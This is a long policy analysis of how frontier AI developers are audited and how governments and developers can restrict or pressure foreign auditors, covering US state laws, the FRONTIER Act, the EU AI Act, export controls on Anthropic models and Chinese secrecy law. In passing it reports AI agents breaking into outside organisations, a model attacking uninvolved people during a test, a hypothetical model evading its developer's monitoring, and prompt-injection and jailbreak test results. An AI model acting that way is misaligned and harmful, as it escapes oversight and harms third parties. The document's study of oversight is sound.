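The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could get a clean report. The law limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to cover certain subjects, including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the internal use of models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

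Illinois developers will have to appoint an independent auditor, though they will still choose which one. The independence requirement concerns the auditor's ties to the company, so it does not by itself exclude a firm in London or Toronto. It is unclear whether the law separately restricts where an auditor may be located.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York's RAISE Act shares most of its definitions and structure with the Illinois law, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that the New York law doesn't require annual audits. A developer subject only to New York's rules can go without an auditor or hire one from any country.

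### California's voluntary system

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations under the state's Government Operations Agency. These organizations will need appropriate expertise, credible methods and independence from the entities they assess, according to a California State Senate press release. AB 1405 creates the state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

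A voluntary framework can't guarantee access to a developer that doesn't join. The framework may matter more later, because a future audit mandate could refer to the registry. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and whether it should define an adequate audit.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who worked on the legislation, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. A legal mandate would help with that, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law.

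Foreign governments are interested in what California does. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations suggested that mid-sized countries could join the state in pressing the largest developers to accept safety guidelines. Finland's deputy foreign minister, Pasi Rajala, also sees a key role for California in working with small nations. Such a coalition might eventually recognise auditors from several countries, but neither official proposed this.

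### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair of the House AI caucus, was still calling for a committee vote.

The bill would create two kinds of audit. The annual compliance audit would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

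The bill doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholding clearly counts, but regulators or courts would have to decide whether a large sales partnership does, such as the one between Anthropic and Faculty's parent company, Accenture.

The annual auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. Apollo has far less access at OpenAI, where the company selects the employees who may discuss confidential matters. But the developer could, for reasons that include US national security, forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. A foreign auditor would then do its most sensitive work inside the developer's home jurisdiction.

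A stricter system would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain a verification organization licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This organization would judge whether the developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it, including for risks from models used only internally. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time and review redactions that seem too broad.

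The developer has less power to restrict access here, and the licensed organization must describe any material limit on its work. The developer's security rules may protect only trade secrets and confidential business information. This list omits national security, which appears in the rules for the annual audit. If Congress kept that difference, a licensed foreign organization would have a somewhat stronger claim to see evidence than an unlicensed one.

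The bill does not specify who pays the licensed organization. Presumably the developer that hires it would, but the bill leaves rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole. That could be difficult for a firm that earns most of its income by auditing AI companies, unless the rules treat audit fees differently from other income.

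One ground for withdrawing an auditor's licence is that models it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's risk standard. This ground would not apply if the auditor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. Auditors would therefore have a reason to report problems, since losing a licence could end their business, whereas under many auditee-pays arrangements their safest course is to keep quiet.

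Neither kind of audit has a rule on the auditor's nationality or location. The bill defines a licensed organization as one "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". This is standard wording for invoking Congress's powers, and it doesn't exclude firms based abroad. The Under Secretary could still exclude them in the licensing rules, and other American laws would still limit what foreigners may see.

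A licensed foreign firm would also need a US official's continued approval to work. The bill would thus make an auditor less dependent on the developer's goodwill but give the developer's home government more influence over the auditor. That trade-off is reasonable for someone who mainly fears that the company will capture its auditor, but much less so for a critic who fears pressure from the US government.

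The bill would also stop states from imposing new auditing duties on developers, which would very probably override Illinois's audit requirement. California's system might survive because it is voluntary. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and its narrower limits on state law.

### The European Union's power to examine models

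The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, examine general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, but doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. The Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Californian developer that does so can therefore be evaluated by the AI Office, a foreign body, without having invited it.

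The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026, including the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Before then, it depended on offers from the companies. In May, OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not reached that stage (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI*).

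An examination normally starts with documents. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the information it needs to check a developer's compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may ask for access through the model's external interface or by other technical means, including the source code. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) adds that officials may question company staff.

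Under European law, a developer that refuses access risks a one-time fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, refusing a licensed organization access would cost at most $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. A rich developer would find either penalty easier to bear than losing the market.

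Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, and does not require the developer to pay them. The experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work carefully and objectively. It is unclear whether accepting free use of models would count against METR.

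The scientific panel, whose 60 members advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, does have nationality rules. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, explains that member states insisted on national quotas. Each member state is to have at least one expert on the panel, and 80 per cent of the members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, which leaves 12 seats for experts from elsewhere. The Commission can waive the one-per-country rule if a country has no suitable candidate or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, thought the quotas unwise because few people know advanced AI well enough to serve.

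These quotas apply only to the panel, which Article 92 mentions as one possible source of experts to evaluate models for the Commission. The article's conditions for individual experts do not include European citizenship, so an American or British specialist could examine an American model for the EU, unless the Commission's more detailed selection rules prevent it. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, already works outside the EU, as a professor at Oxford, and his duties include support for testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

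### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but doesn't require an outsider to do it. The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they meet their legal duties. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

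Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The developer appoints these evaluators, who must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience with model evaluations and sound information security, and must agree to protect confidential business information. The criteria do not include nationality, so a developer in San Francisco may choose an American or a German firm.

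The Code also requires developers to give external evaluators adequate access, information and time. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission, because a developer could use this data to adjust the model to suit the tests.

A developer can forgo outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, though it must then account for the added uncertainty. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could become important. A developer that considered only local firms would be more likely to need it, so foreign evaluators have a practical role even though no rule requires them.

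### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests, about safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She added that the Commission had included guidance on how companies should have external evaluations done. The EU may thus influence the work of evaluators in California without appointing any of them.

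On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into outside organisations. One case was the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. In Dublin that day, Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that she named no companies there. The August requests covered the same topics, so Euronews may have been describing those letters rather than new ones. A request for information does not mean that a company has been found to have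 broken the law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that this exemption settles the question. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company has put into service.

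An unnamed Commission official agreed that the EU wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Act applies to models on the EU market wherever their developer is based, so it matters less than it might seem that the tests took place outside the EU. The dispute is about whether a model can reach that market by accident. On the wording alone, Scannell's reading seems stronger. The Act removes real-world testing from the exemption, but it defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission has a safer argument. Both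 companies already sell other models in Europe and must keep those secure, and questions about how a company contains and monitors its models are relevant to that duty, whichever model escaped.

The AI Office may have no power over an unreleased model even after it causes harm, if Scannell is right, or may gain power only after the model escapes, if the Commission is right. Apollo wants evaluators involved earlier, during training and internal use. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use from the start, but through organizations that the developer's own government licenses.

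### The answers compared

| Text | Who appoints | Who pays | Conflicts barred | Access guaranteed | Foreign auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Unclear | Auditor must be independent; details unclear | Extent unclear | Not excluded by the independence rule; other conditions unclear |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it takes part | Unclear | Verification organizations must be independent of those they assess | None at developers that stay out | Unclear |
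| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), annual audit | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | Financial interest of either side in the other | Records, staff and systems reasonably needed; developer may require work on its premises | Silent, so allowed |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed organization | Developer, from those the government licenses | Silent | Must be independent of the AI industry; details left to regulations | The same, on request, with narrower restrictions | Silent, but licensing rules could add a condition |
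| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | No rule that the developer pays | Experts must be independent of every AI provider | Model access on request, including source code | Allowed; quotas apply only to the scientific panel |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | No rule on fees | Evaluators must be independent | Adequate access, information and time | Allowed; no nationality condition |

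## Can a home government keep foreign auditors away from a model?

None of these laws clearly forbids a foreign auditor, but a developer's own government can still stop one from accessing a model. For 18 days in June 2026, the United States used export controls to keep foreigners away from Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls shut out two public bodies that test models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Neither was auditing Anthropic as a company, so the case is evidence about access to models rather than to internal records.

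### Mythos and Fable, April to October 2026

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, mostly so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. AISI tested the preview and published its assessment about a week after the announcement. Politico spoke to officials at eight European national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

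The US government had not yet imposed any restrictions. The Decoder attributes the gap between AISI and the EU's AI Office to expertise: AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had run at least 16 model tests, while the AI Office had struggled to hire. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, gave a legal reason, that Anthropic had no binding duties in the EU because it had not put the model on the market there.

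The European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos by the time OpenAI made the Commission its offer in May. According to The Decoder, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for access. Anthropic may therefore not have been solely responsible for the slow progress. Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the offer to early June.

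Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use, in the second week of June. AISI had helped test those safeguards before the launch. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

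The government's motive is disputed. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, a flaw it considered minor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's head had refused to fix the problem. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites one unnamed person for a second motive, that officials suspected a group linked to China had got into Mythos. Nobody has reported that the government wanted to obstruct outside testing, though a foreign evaluator loses access whatever the motive. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

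Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, DW reports. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

AISI was using Mythos 5 by July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI cybersecurity evaluation that month in which the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. ENISA had to wait until September for access, and on the 10th Regnier confirmed that it had received the model and was testing it.

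By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September and gave to neither ENISA nor AISI. The press first reported that AISI had not received the model, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access.

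Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An unnamed American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy allowed British tests after the American ones, or the government had not applied it consistently.

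On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reported change concerns Britain, so it does not settle ENISA's position. It is also unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1 since then.

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
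|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested it within about a week of the announcement | No known access |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Was running evaluations in July | Was testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access in September; unclear since | No access in September; unclear since |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Tested it before release | Had it by 10 September |

### How much of the delay came from Washington?

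If Anthropic made its offer on 31 May, ENISA waited 102 days, and the export controls were in force for 18 of them. Even then, the controls may have added little delay, because the two sides had not yet agreed on what ENISA would see. Bloomberg describes "months of wrangling" over the type and scope of access.

Washington may still have been responsible for some of the other 84 days. Bloomberg also reports that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved after the government eased its restrictions, which suggests that Anthropic was unsure what it was allowed to do or was waiting for informal consent. But AISI, also a foreign body seeking Mythos from Anthropic, was at work in July, which counts against this as the main explanation. Washington may have treated Britain better than it treated the EU, but AISI also had an established relationship with Anthropic and did not have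 to negotiate from the beginning.

ENISA had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only a week earlier, so a developer that wanted to give a European agency access could evidently do so quickly, at least for that model.

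Anthropic still has reason to be cautious, because Mythos would be dangerous in the hands of attackers. When a reporter asked in May how the Commission would protect access to the model, Regnier offered no specifics.

Responsibility is harder to divide between company and government in the case of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had withheld the model from AISI for more than three weeks before the White House request became public, and nobody has said when the White House made it. Mint writes that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request". The facts fit that account, but they also fit Anthropic deciding to withhold the model before anyone asked, to avoid another quarrel with the administration.

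If the request was the cause, the government got what it asked for without a legal order. Foreign evaluators would find that hard to contest, because they had no right to the model and there was no order for a court to review. A University of Surrey press release about the June events recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute is more pessimistic. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

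### When showing a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's order of 12 June was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses such letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. It has sent them to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes. Anthropic would have had to apply for an individual licence before giving foreigners access, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

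Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on products that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied these powers to every foreign person in the world, including Britons and Canadians, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

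Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to him on 18 June to ask what evidence and criteria he had used and whether the department had consulted other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the department had not consulted them and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026). A single department could therefore decide to cut off every foreign evaluator.

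The order reached foreigners inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". The rule treats a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as having exported it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a French colleague on a temporary visa, that counts as an export to France. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A similar rule on "deemed reexports" applies abroad, so a London auditor that lawfully holds the technology may need a further licence to show it to a Brazilian employee.

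Using a model through the internet probably doesn't count as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues this on the grounds that the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the source code, the architecture or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, BIS itself did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export.

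The government's best reply is that enough access to a model might amount to a transfer of the technology, because someone could use distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to the model and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

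The essay has the better argument under the existing rules. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown infers that BIS doesn't yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in June to overturn the order, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide.

Even a ruling against the government would protect only the shallowest kind of audit. An evaluator who only queries a model from outside could argue that the developer has released nothing to them. A deeper audit, of the kind that Brundage and colleagues want, may involve source code, weights and training methods. Showing those to a foreigner is much more clearly a release, so the government's legal position gets stronger as the auditor needs to see more.

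A release requires a licence only if the rules control the technology for the recipient's country. The Biden administration wrote such a rule for model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Lawyers describe the rule's current status differently, with the Harvard Law Review essay calling it rescinded and Mayer Brown referring to a policy of not enforcing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also writes that BIS does not currently enforce the licence requirement for weights.

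The United States currently enforces no general licence requirement for weights. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement specific to those two models ended on 30 June, including for deemed exports. An auditor from a friendly country could probably examine an American developer's weights without a licence, if the developer agreed. But other export rules and sanctions still apply to some countries and users, and the Commerce Department could send another letter at any time, so a cautious legal department has reasons to refuse a foreign auditor even when no rule requires it to.

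American and European law could also conflict. If the European Commission used its new powers to demand access to a model and the US Commerce Department forbade the developer to grant it, the developer would have to disobey one of them. Most American companies would probably obey the American government, because it can prosecute their executives at home.

### Foreign staff at an American auditor

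The June order applied to any foreign national, and nobody has reported an exception for evaluators, so it would also have affected an American auditor with foreign staff. Suppose such an auditor had six people embedded at Anthropic, including a Canadian and an Indian, both on temporary visas. On the evening of 12 June, those two would have had to stop using the models, even inside Anthropic's office, while the other four could lawfully have continued. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers, but sorting six auditors by nationality is far easier than sorting millions of users, so a future order might remove only the foreign auditors.

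The first relaxation let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, along with the foreign employees of organisations on the government's list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Canadian in the example could have used the model as an employee of Anthropic but not as an employee of an auditor missing from the list. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so AISI was probably not among them.

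Axios reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An auditor that had just criticised the administration or a developer close to it could not have been sure of staying on the list.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors could access the models, including through automated tools. To keep working under a similar order, an auditor would also have to make sure that its American citizens and permanent residents could finish an audit without other staff. A large consultancy could arrange that, but it would be much harder for a small nonprofit whose only specialist in, say, model deception is British.

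### What a foreign auditor can see at a Chinese developer

Chinese law creates comparable obstacles for foreign auditors of Chinese developers, mainly through rules on data and secrecy. Companies must store important data in China and get approval before sending it abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official permission. The EU's AI Office might count as such a body. If so, the Chinese companies that received its questions in August would need Beijing's consent before providing some of the answers.

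China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, includes science and technology among the subjects that can be secret. Its counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, also covers unclassified documents and data that bear on national security and interests. Neither law mentions AI audits, so a company lawyer deciding whether a foreigner may read a training log, or a report on a model's cyberattack skills, has little guidance, and a wrong guess could have serious consequences. Having the auditor read the file in Beijing avoids the rule on sending data abroad, but revealing a secret to a foreigner is still illegal.

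If a home government blocks access, foreign auditors are left mostly with what the developer has already made public or cleared for release: its products, its technical papers and, for many Chinese models, the weights. Foreign regulators met similar limits when they sought the working papers of Chinese accounting firms.

Foreign auditors can still do a good deal of testing when a model's weights are published. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the same Commerce Department that cut off Mythos, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because it could download the weights and run the models on its own servers. It compared the DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and resistance to misuse.

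CAISI found the DeepSeek models weaker and less secure. In one test, it planted malicious instructions in material given to AI agents. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as the American frontier models were. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

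CAISI, an American government agency, has an obvious interest in finding Chinese models inferior. Some of its comparison may also be uneven, since two of the leading American models were available only through their developers' services, which can add protections that bare weights lack. But anyone who doubts CAISI's results for DeepSeek can download the same weights and repeat the tests. Outsiders can't check METR's findings about Anthropic this way, because most of the evidence is secret.

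CAISI was in some ways better placed than an embedded evaluator. DeepSeek could not shorten CAISI's timetable or edit its report, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could take back the published weights. A home government that wants to keep foreign auditors away from a model has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

Tests of this kind show how a model behaves but reveal almost nothing about the company's practices. CAISI could not learn from the weights whether DeepSeek uses stronger models internally, what its own safety tests found before release, or whether staff raised objections. It also could not check who has access to the company's unreleased models, how DeepSeek monitors its agents, or whether it has had an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Nor could it establish how safe DeepSeek's own chatbot is, because a company can add filters that are not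 part of the weights. To answer those questions, a foreign auditor would need interviews and internal records, which it could get only if both the company and the Chinese authorities allowed it.

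## Can an auditor abroad still be put under pressure?

Some foreign auditors will get enough access, despite export rules and secrecy laws, to find a serious problem. Suppose a London firm audits a Californian developer under a confidentiality contract. It learns that one of the developer's internal models has repeatedly evaded the developer's monitoring, and that managers knew. The developer says the evidence is confidential and refuses to let the firm publish it, but the firm still wants to.

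No known case involves a government putting pressure on an AI auditor abroad. The closest cases involve campaigners, judges and a due diligence firm. They are evidence of what governments can do to people whose inquiries they dislike, but much weaker evidence of how likely a government is to do it to an AI auditor.

### What the developer can do

The developer's easiest response is to end the firm's access, which it can do without going to court. If the firm's parent company also does business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, the developer can threaten that business too.

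The developer needs a court or an arbitrator to stop this particular report. A Californian injunction would have limited force in London, because English courts traditionally enforce foreign judgments only when they are for a fixed sum of money. But the developer can ask the High Court in London for an injunction on the ground that the firm is about to breach a confidence.

English law gives the firm some protection. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a court should not block publication before a trial unless the claimant is likely to win, and the firm can argue that the public interest outweighs its promise of secrecy. In 2004 the House of Lords lifted an injunction that had stopped the Liverpool Echo from publishing corruption allegations based on documents from a nightclub company's former financial controller. In 2018, however, the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the Daily Telegraph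 from publishing misconduct allegations against a businessman, partly because the complainants had signed confidentiality agreements. The London firm has also signed such an agreement, but a dangerous AI model is a stronger reason for disclosure than either newspaper had.

An American court might treat the firm better. US courts are unusually reluctant to forbid publication in advance, although signing a confidentiality agreement weakens that protection. In 2024 a California court dismissed a lawsuit by the social media platform X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group with a British head that X had accused of a smear campaign, according to TRT World's *'I won't be bullied away from my life's work'*. Unlike the London firm, the group had not received confidential information under an audit contract.

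Arbitration is harder to escape. Many commercial contracts require disputes to go to private arbitrators, and under the New York Convention of 1958 British courts enforce foreign awards with few exceptions. If arbitrators in San Francisco ordered the firm to pay $10 million, the developer could collect the money in London. A small auditor might drop the disputed paragraphs just to avoid the legal costs.

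### Subpoenas and British assistance

The US government could demand the firm's evidence with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. If the firm has an office in San Francisco, the authorities can serve the subpoena there and may demand papers kept in London. In the early 1980s, a US grand jury sought records that the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, held in the Caribbean, and prosecutors served the subpoena on its Miami office. The bank objected that local secrecy law forbade it to comply, but American courts fined it $25,000 a day, for a total of $1.825 million.

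If the auditor has no American office where investigators can serve a demand, they would normally have to ask for British help. The two countries have a treaty on mutual assistance in criminal cases, but British authorities take time to review each request and can refuse some. British ministers can also forbid a firm to comply with certain foreign demands under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. This is probably the clearest advantage of being based abroad, since a second government can delay or block some demands.

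The firm could lose that advantage through its choice of cloud provider. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must hand over data they control wherever they store it. If the London firm keeps its interview notes with Microsoft or Google, investigators might get them without asking Britain. The firm could reduce this risk by encrypting the notes and keeping the only keys.

A subpoena can expose the employees who helped with a report, though it doesn't stop the report. Extradition would be a far more serious threat to the auditors themselves, but publication alone would be a weak basis for it. Extradition generally requires conduct that is a crime in both countries, and English law has no general offence of stealing trade secrets.

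### Visas

In December 2025 the Trump administration barred five Europeans from the United States, as Fortune (2025) reported. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the UK-based Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German nonprofit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of "extraterritorial censorship" for pressing American platforms to suppress opinions.

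An embedded auditor has to be in the United States, whereas a campaigner can criticise a platform from Berlin. A visa refusal would therefore deprive the London firm of its best access. The US government could not do the same to an American auditor staffed by US citizens, because it has to let them in.

Foreigners who live in the United States have more to lose. Ahmed, who has an American wife and daughter, is a permanent resident, so the ban could lead to his detention and deportation. He sued, and a judge temporarily barred his arrest. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in September 2026, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026). If the London firm moved a British engineer to San Francisco to be near the developer, that engineer would be easier to threaten than colleagues who stayed at home.

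Rubio complained about speech on social media, and nobody has reported that he applied the policy to people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities. But in *CITR v Rubio* (2026), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research alleges that the policy grew beyond the five people named into a campaign against foreigners who work in fields including fact-checking, compliance, and trust and safety. An expert whom the European Commission appointed to examine an American model would most closely resemble the people already targeted, because the State Department had attacked Breton for his part in a European law on digital platforms.

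In July 2026 the judge in that case halted the policy while the lawsuit continues. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the researchers, says they can now work without fear of retaliatory visa denials or deportations. But the order is temporary, and it is unclear how far it protects people who live abroad.

### Sanctions

US sanctions can hurt an auditor who never leaves London. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on foreigners who take part in certain investigations by the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The court's British chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost his bank accounts, his US visa and his Microsoft-provided court email address, according to Newsday. The blocked accounts included some in Britain. Microsoft has said it never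 suspended its services to the court as a whole. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, immediately lost the use of her credit cards.

British and European banks generally don't have to obey American sanctions. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that a European bank may still close a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its business in the United States. Sanctions can also affect relatives. Courthouse News reports that, according to Khan, his former wife's bank froze her account after he sent her money for their children.

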